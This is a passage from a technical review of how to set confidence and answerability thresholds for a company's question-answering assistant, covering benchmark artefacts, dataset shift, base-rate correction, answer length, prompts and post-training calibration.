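If answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, a program may be able to separate them without understanding them. Wagner (*Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, 2026) and Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026) tested this with classifiers that count words and ignore their order. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents. The table also includes SUM, a set of paired mathematical problems in which one is solvable and the other has a small edit that makes it unsolvable.

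| Dataset | AUROC from word counts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 0.98 | Zhang and colleagues |
| SelfAware | 0.94 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| SelfAware | 0.87 | Wagner |
| KUQ | 0.94 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| CREPE | 0.59 | Wagner |
| MuSiQue, in pairs | 0.48 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| SUM | 0.24 | Kamiński and colleagues |

The two figures for SelfAware are both high, although they come from different samples and different word weightings. As Kamiński and colleagues point out, SelfAware and KUQ take their answerable questions from trivia sets and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so a question's label coincides with its genre. A word-based classifier trained on one of these datasets separated the classes in the other with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91.

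On RepLiQA, text length alone predicts the label well. A classifier that used only the number of words in the question and in the passage had a balanced accuracy of 0.953, higher than either of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on language models' activations.

Word counts help little on CREPE, whose questions all come from one forum, and not at all on the paired datasets. In the MuSiQue test, each question appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't. The AUROC of 0.24 on SUM is below chance, probably because the classifier had often trained on a near-identical problem with the opposite label. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, word-based classifiers also did little better than guessing on SQuAD 2.0.

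Such cues make a threshold look more reliable than it is. Suppose a score partly reflects how philosophical a question sounds. On SelfAware, the trivia questions might all score above 0.8 and the philosophical ones below 0.3. Any threshold in between would separate the classes perfectly, so the developers could not use the benchmark to choose between 0.4 and 0.7.

But employees ask plain factual questions whether or not the documents answer them. A question about parental leave for contractors is worded the same whether or not the handbook covers them. If nearly all the company's questions scored above 0.7, the system would answer almost everything, including questions it should decline.

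Wagner's results fit this account. Classifiers trained on the activations of five models separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. New classifiers trained on CREPE's questions reached only 0.69 to 0.73 on that benchmark, where ordinary answer confidence was close to chance. But wording doesn't explain all of the success on SelfAware. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, their classifiers still reached 0.81 to 0.92.

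A benchmark can also favour a score because the model behind it was trained on that benchmark. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compares ways to detect questions that a set of documents doesn't answer. On SQuAD, the best was a score from an answer-extraction model trained on SQuAD, with an AUROC of 0.86, while a relevance score from a model trained on MS MARCO, another public question-answering dataset, reached 0.63. On MS MARCO, the relevance score reached 0.83 and the answer-extraction score 0.70. The choice of benchmark would therefore have determined which score looked better to a developer, even before they set a threshold. *Signed but Steerable* concludes that cutoffs for such scores need calibration on the domain where they will be used.

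### Systems without target labels

Several published systems have used parts of the proxy procedure in place of target labels. *Question-Based Retrieval using Atomic Units for Enterprise RAG* (2024) uses machine-generated questions to search company documents. To estimate how many of those questions the text answered, the paper used a language model, Flan-T5-Large, to give yes-or-no verdicts. It tested the model on the 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0, then applied it to questions generated from another dataset. A yes-or-no verdict has no visible threshold, but the model still has a tendency to say yes or no, and the SQuAD 2.0 test measures that tendency only for SQuAD's questions.

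*Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking via Cross-Task Transfer* (2021) used question-answering datasets to train a model for a different task, working out what a user had asked for in a conversation, such as a price range for a hotel. Each detail was treated as a question, and artificial unanswerable questions in training stood in for details the user had not mentioned. This method had no adjustable cutoff either, but the share of unanswerable questions in training had a similar effect. With too few, the model failed to recognise that details were unmentioned, and with too many, it replied "none" too often. In the target conversations, 55% of the details were unmentioned.

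*CtrlA* describes a system that retrieves documents only when it needs them, so it requires a measure of the model's confidence. The researchers tested their measure on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but replaced the answerable ones with 50 very easy questions written by GPT-4 because they considered the originals too hard to guarantee a confident reply. The resulting set tests clearly whether the measure responds to confidence at all. It would be a poor basis for a threshold, because it leaves out moderately difficult questions, whose scores are likely to lie near the cutoff.

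Kamiński and colleagues tested something closer to the full procedure. They trained a classifier on all but one of their domains and used held-out questions from those domains to convert its score into an estimated probability that a question was unanswerable. On the remaining domain, the system abstained whenever that probability exceeded 0.5.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, also took their score from labelled source questions, but they set the cutoff at the median score of unlabelled target questions instead of reusing the source threshold. The system therefore judged half of the target questions unanswerable. This worked because they had built each dataset with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If one in ten of the company's questions were unanswerable, a cutoff at the median would withhold answers to at least four answerable questions for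 every unanswerable one.

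## Does a threshold that rejects unanswerable questions also reject wrong answers?

After the model drafts an answer, each question the company's assistant receives falls into one of three classes. In class C, the documents answer the question and the draft is correct. In class W, the documents answer the question but the draft is wrong. In class U, the documents don't answer the question. A better model can move a question from W to C, but not out of U.

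The assistant should show its correct answers to answerable questions (C) and withhold both its wrong answers to answerable questions (W) and its answers to unanswerable ones (U). A benchmark that separates only answerable from unanswerable questions puts C and W in the same class, so showing a wrong answer in W counts as a success.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 questions. The documents answer 900 of them, and the model gets 630 of those right and 270 wrong. The developers borrow a threshold that withholds 70% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, and assume for now that it treats right and wrong answers alike. The assistant then shows these answers:

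| | C | W | U | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 630 | 270 | 100 | 37% |
| Borrowed threshold | 567 | 243 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Perfect rejection of U only | 630 | 270 | 0 | 30% |

The last row shows the best possible result on the benchmark, which is still well over the company's 20% limit. Rejecting U can't bring the risk below the model's error rate on answerable questions unless the threshold also rejects some of W.

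### An early test

Kamath and colleagues tested in 2020 whether the two tasks help each other. They trained BERT, a small language model, to answer questions by picking out a span of words from a passage. They trained one version on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, and another on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. For each version, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's mistakes and used its output as the score. The test questions were all answerable, so every mistake belonged to W.

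The unanswerable questions made almost no difference. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 18.47 for the first version and 18.38 for the second. With answer probability as the score, the figures were 20.54 and 20.81. A perfect ordering of the first version's answers would have given 9.64, so there was plenty of room to improve.

They also tried the reverse, using a cutoff on confidence to identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They measured exact match, the share of questions on which the system's response is identical to the reference. Even with cutoffs chosen to maximise exact match, the error-predicting classifier scored only 54.0 and answer probability 53.1, compared with the 48.9 that would have come from giving every question the most common response.

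BERT is now very old, and the version in the second test was trained without any unanswerable questions. Newer models can output "I don't know", and their activations contain more information about the question than BERT's. Wagner's experiments on such models help explain why a threshold that rejects unanswerable questions does not necessarily reject wrong answers.

### Where the three classes lie

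Wagner tested five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware. SelfAware's questions come without documents, so U means that nobody could give a definite answer. Each model answered 240 or 300 questions, half of them answerable, and got between 28% and 42% of the answerable ones right. W was therefore larger than C for every model.

For each model, Wagner trained four simple classifiers. Two took answer confidence as input: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and how spread out the model's prediction was for the first token. The other two took the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. One classifier in each pair learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the other learned to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These were their AUROCs across the five models:

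| Input | Right vs wrong answers | Answerable vs unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The bottom-right figures overstate how well the activations detect unanswerable questions, because SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in wording. The top row doesn't have that problem. Answer confidence predicts fairly well whether an answer is right, but very poorly whether the question has an answer.

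The class averages make the pattern easier to picture. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, they were as follows, on standardised scales:

| | C | W | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability score | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Plotted by confidence and answerability, these three points form an L with W at the corner. A cutoff of 0 on the answerability score would reject most of U but accept most of W along with C. A cutoff on confidence would reject W and U at similar rates. The other four models showed the same pattern. The difference in confidence between W and U was at most 35% of the difference between C and W. The difference in answerability between C and W was at most 7% of the difference between W and U.

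The answerability classifier was trained on examples in which C and W had the same label, which could explain why it scored them similarly. Wagner tested this by leaving all of W out of the training data. The new classifiers still scored wrong answers much like right ones. They separated W from U with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but C from W with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

The averages suggest that confidence is the better score for the company, since it puts C above both W and U. But a benchmark that labels only answerability is a poor guide to where to set the confidence cutoff. Gemma answered 28% of the answerable questions correctly, so its average confidence on answerable questions was about $0.28 \times 0.77 - 0.72 \times 0.23 \approx 0.05$, compared with −0.05 on unanswerable ones. The two classes the developers would be trying to separate have nearly the same average confidence,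 even though the classifier built on confidence separated Gemma's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82.

This finding applies to ordinary answer confidence, and other scores based on a model's output can do better. Before each model answered, Wagner also asked it whether it could answer the question correctly. The probability of "yes" separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

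### Questions with a false premise

Some questions assume something false. For example, an employee might ask how to claim the weekend allowance when the company has never had one. The question looks ordinary, and a model can easily write a fluent answer to it. Wagner tested the same five models on 500 questions with a false assumption from CREPE, the Reddit dataset, and on 500 without one.

Answer confidence separated false-premise questions from sound ones at or barely above chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58. P(True) did no better, at 0.54 to 0.58. Asking the model whether the question rested on a false premise gave 0.64 to 0.67 on four models and 0.43 on the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, which classified nearly every question as sound. A cutoff on any of these scores would either accept most false-premise questions or reject a large share of the sound ones.

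Classifiers trained on activations did somewhat better, but they also rejected many sound questions. Wagner set a cutoff meant to keep answers to false-premise questions within 15%, and checked it on separate labelled data. Four of the five models passed, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in a new set. CREPE questions call for long explanations, which Wagner did not mark as right or wrong, so this test can't show how the cutoff affects W.

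### Giving a reason for abstaining

A model can also be asked whether the problem lies in the question or in its own ability. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models three options: answer the question, report that it is ambiguous or lacks necessary information, or report that it is well defined but beyond the model's ability. The second option corresponds to U. The third is the right choice for questions that would otherwise end up in W.

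On questions that required factual knowledge, the models were much better at recognising faulty questions than their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 72.0 for faulty questions and 29.0 for its own limits, and Qwen3-8B had 69.8 and 4.0. On mathematics, some models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 mini, for instance, scored 60.2 for faulty questions and 89.5 for its own limits.

A low score for recognising limits doesn't always mean that a model gave wrong answers. One question asked what joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a certain leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague. Ren and colleagues count that as a failure because the reason is wrong, but it would be a good abstention for the company.

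Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, tested the reverse: whether training a model to avoid wrong answers also helps it abstain on unanswerable questions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it most for a right answer, less for "I don't know", and not at all for a wrong answer. The problems were not labelled to show which ones the model should skip. They then tested the model on *AbstentionBench*, the collection of unanswerable questions from many fields. With instructions to be more cautious, its average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 to 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size.

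Learning to abstain on hard problems may also help a model with unanswerable questions. But on a dataset with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, even a model that never answers gets an F1 of 0.67.

### Two thresholds with separate error budgets

If one score detects U and another detects W, a system can use both. In the policy that Wagner proposes, a model answers only if its answerability score is at least $\tau_A$ and its confidence is at least $\tau_C$. Each kind of mistake has its own limit:

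$$P(\text{answer} \mid U) \le 0.15, \qquad P(\text{answer} \mid W) \le 0.50.$$

The aim is to show as many right answers as possible within these limits. Wagner trained the scores and chose both thresholds on the first of three parts of the data, then froze them. The second part gave upper bounds on the two error rates, with 90% confidence that both bounds hold. A policy passed if both bounds were within the limits. Wagner used the third part to measure how many right answers the policy showed.

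Wagner compared this policy with a threshold on each score alone and with a learned combination, which merges the two scores into one number. The results for the two largest models were:

| Policy | Right answers shown, Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers shown, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 5 of 16 | 7 of 17 (failed) |
| Answerability threshold only | 7 of 16 | 6 of 17 |
| Two thresholds | 12 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
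| Learned combination | 13 of 16 | 8 of 17 (failed) |

Llama-3.1-8B kept 75% of its right answers with two thresholds, 31% with a confidence threshold and 81% with the learned combination. The learned combination kept only one more right answer than the two thresholds did. For the three smaller models, the test data contained only 8 to 11 right answers, and the two-threshold policy failed to meet its limits on all three. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold policy met its limits in 68 of them and kept 59% of the right answers on average, so the 75% in the main experiment was somewhat lucky.

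The limit on W is also much looser than the company's limit on selective risk. Suppose a model gets 420 of 1,000 answerable questions right, about the same accuracy as Llama's. If the policy shows 75% of the right answers and half of the 580 wrong ones, it shows 315 right answers and 290 wrong ones. The selective risk is then 48%, even before any unanswerable questions are counted. Llama did better than its limit required, showing only 3 of 18 wrong answers in the second part of the data. But with so few examples, no two-threshold policy could pass a limit of 30% on any of the five models.

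Without labels, a company could use at most half of this policy. A benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions might supply $\tau_A$, but setting $\tau_C$ requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

### When missing evidence causes most of the errors

The case for tuning on unanswerable questions is strongest for systems that search documents. If the search misses the relevant page of a manual, the question may be unanswerable from the passages the model receives, even though the manual contains the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three ways such a system can fail. The search can miss the right source, the system can leave the crucial text out of the model's input, or the model can have the text and still answer wrongly. For the model, the first two produce U and the third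 produces W.

The shares of wrong answers caused by failed searches and by mishandled evidence vary a lot between systems. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) examined 200 errors from a system that searches in several rounds, and attributed 32.5% to failed searches and 31.0% to the model mishandling the right evidence. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sampled 100 bad answers from an assistant for technical documentation and traced only 19% to failed searches. More were incomplete or garbled details such as commands and version numbers.

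*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) reports that a simple keyword search of intelligence reports put at least one relevant passage in its top ten results for 93% to 96% of questions. Even when given the right passages, the best model tested produced flawed answers to 28% of factual questions and 70% of questions about risks. A threshold that detected only missing evidence would have let nearly all of those flawed answers through.

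Models can answer correctly even when the evidence is insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer each question. When it didn't, leading models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but they were still right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, filled a small gap or guessed correctly. Withholding every answer that lacked sufficient evidence would have discarded all of these correct answers.

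Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgment about evidence with the model's confidence, using labelled answers to set the weight of each. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often need several facts, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by over 5 percentage points when it answered about 70% of questions. On another dataset, MuSiQue, the judgment about evidence did not help Gemma 27B, a weaker model that got only 18% of the questions right.

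Training a model to recognise missing evidence can also reduce unsupported answers to answerable questions. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a model trained only to answer gave unsupported answers to 24.8% of answerable questions. Training it to recognise insufficient evidence cut this to 8.3%, with some loss of answer quality. An unsupported answer can still be right, so these figures don't measure W directly.

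A company, though, may count a lucky answer as a mistake. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial document-search products, including one made by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. They asked each product 1,000 factual questions, three times each. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. All three products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered. But on those 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 9 of 54 times, OpenAI's 12 and Google's 53.

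Of those 74 answers, 45 were correct, because the models had learned the facts in training. Google's product gave about 90 wrong answers in total, 20 of them to the 18 questions with missing evidence. If every answer without support in the documents counts as an error, the total rises to about 123, with 53 from those 18 questions. The company has good reason to count this way, since its hotel allowance is unpublished and a model can't have learned it from public text.

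A threshold tuned on unanswerable questions can therefore be enough if the model rarely gets answerable questions wrong and many of the questions it receives are unanswerable. Suppose the documents answer only 700 of the company's 1,000 questions, but the model gets only 5% of those 700 wrong. With no threshold, the selective risk is 33.5%. The borrowed threshold from the first example, which withholds answers to 70% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, lowers the risk to 17%, within the company's limit. In the first example, the same threshold left the risk at 32.5%, mainly because the model got 30% of the answerable questions wrong. To find out which example is closer to its own case, the company would have to mark some of the model's answers to questions that its documents cover.

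## Why does one threshold give different error rates on different tasks?

The same borrowed threshold gave the company a selective risk of 32.5% in one example and 17% in the other because the examples differed in how many questions the documents covered and how often the model answered those questions correctly. Such differences are called dataset shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For a threshold, the relevant input is the score, and four kinds of change are worth distinguishing.

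| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The mix of questions | The benchmark has mostly easy questions, but employees ask mostly hard ones |
| The base rate | Half the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, but only a tenth of the company's |
| The level of the scores | The assistant writes full sentences instead of names and dates, so its answer probabilities are lower |
| The meaning of a score | The model is as confident about supplier contracts as about Wikipedia, but less often right |

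These changes often occur together, and a new mix or base rate can itself alter how often answers with a given score are right. Developers can use a formula to correct for a known base rate, but they need labelled answers to detect that a given score now corresponds to a different accuracy.

### A different mix of questions

In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets two kinds of question. Simple lookups score 0.95, and comparisons between two rules score 0.75. Both scores are perfectly calibrated and above the threshold of 0.7, so the assistant answers every question.

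| | Lookups | Comparisons | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| Company | 20% | 80% | 21% |

The model is as accurate on each kind of question as before, but the risk is now over the company's 20% limit. To get back under it, the developers would have to raise the threshold above 0.75, so that the model answers only the lookups, or withhold its answers to some of the comparisons, chosen at random.

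Under the cost rule with $t = 0.7$, they wouldn't need to change anything, because all these answers are still worth showing. According to Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, covariate shift is fairly harmless in principle because the probabilities need no correction.

A score that is calibrated on the benchmark stays calibrated on another task only if it captures everything about a question that affects the model's chance of being right. Suppose half the benchmark answers scoring 0.8 are about travel and half are about maintenance, and the model gets 90% of the travel answers and 70% of the maintenance answers right. Together, 80% are right, so the score looks calibrated. If 90% of a company's answers at that score are about maintenance, only 72% of them are right, even though the model's accuracy on each topic is the same.

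### A different share of unanswerable questions

In label shift, the share of each class changes, but the distribution of questions within each class stays the same. To see how much this can matter, suppose the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions are normally distributed, with means of 1 and −1 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 for both. For simplicity, assume that the model's answers to answerable questions are always right, so its only mistakes are answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one.

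Let $p$ be the share of questions that are answerable. To make the fewest mistakes, the system should answer at score $s$ if answerable questions are more common at that score than unanswerable ones:

$$p\,e^{-(s-1)^2/2} > (1-p)\,e^{-(s+1)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and simplifying leaves $2s > \log\frac{1-p}{p}$, so the best threshold is

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

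The threshold is 0 when there are equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as in many benchmarks. At that threshold, the system answers 84.1% of answerable questions and 15.9% of unanswerable ones. Those two rates don't depend on $p$, but the results for users do.

| Answerable share | Best threshold | Unanswerable share of answered questions, threshold 0 | Mistakes, threshold 0 | Mistakes, best threshold |
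|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 90% | −1.10 | 2.1% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| 10% | +1.10 | 62.9% | 15.9% | 7.0% |

The 62.9% can be checked with a count of 1,000 questions, of which 100 are answerable. The system answers 84 of those and 143 of the 900 unanswerable ones, so 143 of its 227 answers, or 63%, are to unanswerable questions.

When 90% of questions are answerable, a threshold of 0 is too strict, even though only 2.1% of the questions it lets through are unanswerable. Out of every 1,000 questions, it withholds answers to 143 answerable ones in order to stop 84 unanswerable ones.

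When only 10% of questions are answerable, the threshold with the fewest mistakes may still give an error rate above a company's limit, because about 26% of the questions the system answers are unanswerable. To lower that share to 15.9%, the level on the benchmark, the developers would need a threshold of about 1.48. The system would then answer only 32% of the answerable questions.

A developer can't see any of this from balanced accuracy. In this example, whatever the mix, balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0, where it equals 84.1%.

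Base rates of hallucination vary widely between tasks. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) sorted existing datasets of true and hallucinated model responses into ten groups by task. The share of hallucinated responses ranged from about 40% to about 95%. For world-knowledge questions, it was 95% in the data used to set thresholds and 80% in the test data.

Each detector used a single threshold, set on the pooled data, for every group. On world knowledge, five detectors all had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and for faithful responses) of 44.5. Flagging every response would score almost exactly the same when 80% are hallucinated. The groups also differed in subject and length, so the base rate was probably not the only cause.

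### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

If the score is a calibrated probability, a formula can adjust it. Let $\eta$ be the probability, calibrated on the source, that a question is answerable. If the answerable share is $p$ in the source and $q$ in the target, the corrected probability is

$$\eta' = \frac{\frac{q}{p}\,\eta}{\frac{q}{p}\,\eta + \frac{1-q}{1-p}\,(1-\eta)}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule and is simpler in terms of odds, the form that Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) use in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*:

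$$\frac{\eta'}{1-\eta'} = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a question has an 80% chance of being answerable, or odds of 4 to 1, estimated from a benchmark where half the questions are answerable. If 10% of the company's questions are answerable, the developers should multiply those odds by 1/9, which gives a probability of 31%. If 90% are answerable, they should multiply the original odds by 9, which gives 97%.

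*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs this correction. In its example, the classes are equally common in the source, but one makes up 80% of the target. The ideal classifier for the source is perfectly calibrated on the source but miscalibrated on the target. When it gives a probability of 0.5 to the class that is more common there, the correct probability is 0.8.

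The formula also gives a threshold close to the 0.7 that Sun and colleagues chose by hand for SQuAD 2.0. The odds that a question is answerable are half as high in the test set as in the training set, so a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to an uncorrected one of 0.67.

The correction assumes label shift, which means that answerable questions in the target must resemble answerable questions in the source, and likewise for unanswerable ones. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable in many clinical settings, because a disease tends to cause the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. The assumption is harder to defend for the company, because SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are deliberately tricky, while employees just ask about things the manuals leave out.

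Developers also need to know $q$, and estimating it without labels takes further assumptions. If label shift is in doubt, even the exact value of $q$ isn't enough to determine the right adjustment. Tasche studies this problem in banking, where lenders often know roughly what share of borrowers will default but not which ones. Many adjustments give probabilities with the right average. A lender could use the formula above, for example, or multiply every probability by the same factor and cap the results at 1. These adjustments give individual borrowers different probabilities, and the known default rate doesn't show which adjustment is right.

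### When all the scores move

With the earlier normal distributions and equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, lowering every score on the target by 1 moves the means to 0 and −2. At a threshold of 0, the system then answers 50% of the answerable questions, down from 84%, and 2% of the unanswerable ones, down from 16%. If the scores rise by 1 instead, it answers 98% of the answerable questions and 50% of the unanswerable ones, so about a third of the questions it answers are unanswerable.

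The AUROC is 0.92 in all three cases because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The base rate doesn't affect it either, because AUROC compares one question from each class. Flores and colleagues say that AUROC describes an ideally calibrated version of a score rather than the score's actual values.

A good AUROC on the target task therefore shows that some threshold would separate the classes well, but it is no evidence that a borrowed threshold is right. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an example from outside question answering. When a detector moved to new domains, its average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but a threshold set for 5% false positives gave a false positive rate of 26% or more in the worst twentieth of cases. A developer also needs target labels to compute AUROC, and could use the same labels to set the threshold.

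### Answer length

Longer answers are one reason why scores move. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Each of these is below 1, so every extra token lowers the product, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 40-token answer has a probability of 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 that suits a benchmark of names and dates would reject the longer answer, although the model was equally sure of each token.

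Averaging over the tokens removes this effect but can make longer text look less uncertain. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found this for two of the several scores they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports a likely reason: models give higher probabilities to tokens near the end of a response than near the beginning.

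In mathematics, longer answers were also more often wrong, so the averaged scores tended to rise as accuracy fell. In translation, quality hardly depended on length, so Vashurin and colleagues could correct the scores without labels by fitting a straight line of score against length and subtracting it. For mathematics, they used labelled answers to work out how much of the trend to keep.

Answer length can also make a score look better on a benchmark than it is. Santilli and colleagues compared seven automatic ways of marking answers with human marks on 450 answers. Some common methods, which count overlapping words or compare sentence representations, favoured certain lengths. Under these methods, answer length was a competitive score for predicting whether an answer would be marked right. When language models did the marking, length ranked last among the scores.

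### Prompts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated the prompt's effect on confidence by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it, across five open models and four datasets. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had produced them. A threshold of 0.5 would reject most of the answers after the bare question and accept most of them after the full prompt.

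Most of this change came from the instructions. When the prompt contained only the question, the average was 0.185. Adding an instruction to reply with only a short guess raised it to 0.562. The prompt also changed the ranking. The average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the full prompt.

Recalibrating the scores didn't remove the problem, because a recalibration fitted under one prompt didn't carry over fully to the other. Kim and Kang found that it did worse than one fitted under the prompt in use, for every combination of model and dataset and in both directions. They recommend setting a threshold in the context where the system will use the score, which supports running the benchmark with the product's own prompt, as in step 3 of proxy calibration. In real use, changing the prompt would also change the answers, so these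 figures don't capture the full effect of a prompt change.

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on whether the answer appears to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on the same answers to multiple-choice questions, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 0.158 higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own. When the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 0.268 on a scale from 0 to 1. If developers tuned a P(True) threshold with the draft answer pasted into the user's message, but the product asked the P(True) question directly after the model's own reply, the assistant would answer too often.

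Some scores are less sensitive to small changes of wording. In *I-CALM* (2026), four paraphrases of a prompt had little effect on the calibration of stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable on four question-answering datasets, especially when only the request for an answer changed. The paraphrases in both papers kept the same meaning, whereas Kim and Kang added and removed whole instructions and measured token probabilities.

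### Post-training

Post-training turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers usually build on a model that has been through this stage, which also changes scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

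| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. Their calibration error rose by 0.158 on average. Most of the increase came from the training itself, and 0.027 came from the chat format (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's).

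Stated confidence shows a similar difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 models and found an average calibration error of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models, which have had no post-training. Adding cues such as approval or criticism to the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' internal probabilities.

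The company's threshold could therefore become outdated when a provider releases a new version of the same model, even if the new version is better. An unchanged AUROC would be weak evidence that the threshold still works. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning improved its accuracy but left its AUROC at about 0.81. Fine-tuning it on correct examples instead restored its calibration.

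### When the same score means something else

A model can also be less accurate on the new task without being correspondingly less confident. Kamath and colleagues compared the answer probabilities of their SQuAD-trained BERT with its accuracy on SQuAD and on five other question-answering datasets. Answers with a probability of about 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets. A developer who accepted answers at this probability because about one in five was wrong on SQuAD would see more than half of them be wrong on the other datasets.

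BERT's probabilities were lower on the other datasets, but not by enough to match the drop in its accuracy. It answered 81% of all SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 48% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 18% on SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with snippets from web searches. All the questions were answerable, so a different share of unanswerable ones can't explain the gap.

Part of the difference in error rates comes from how answers are marked. SQuAD's test questions accept several versions of an answer, but its training questions give only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one version in the test as well, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD: about 60% of the answers it gave a probability of 0.6 were correct, compared with 80% when several versions were accepted. BERT was still overconfident on the other datasets.

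A model that is overconfident on a new dataset may still tend to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If all the company's questions came from one unfamiliar source, a higher threshold might therefore work well. Choosing a threshold is harder when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed, because 0.6 lets through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions, and a higher threshold withholds mostly right answers to the familiar ones.

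Some newer models have a score that matches accuracy more consistently across tasks. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested one such score, the share of a model's samples that gave the most common answer. For base models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters that answered in a word or a sentence, this score was well calibrated on question-answering datasets. When 70% of a model's samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. If a score is well calibrated on both source and target, the cost rule gives the same threshold on both.

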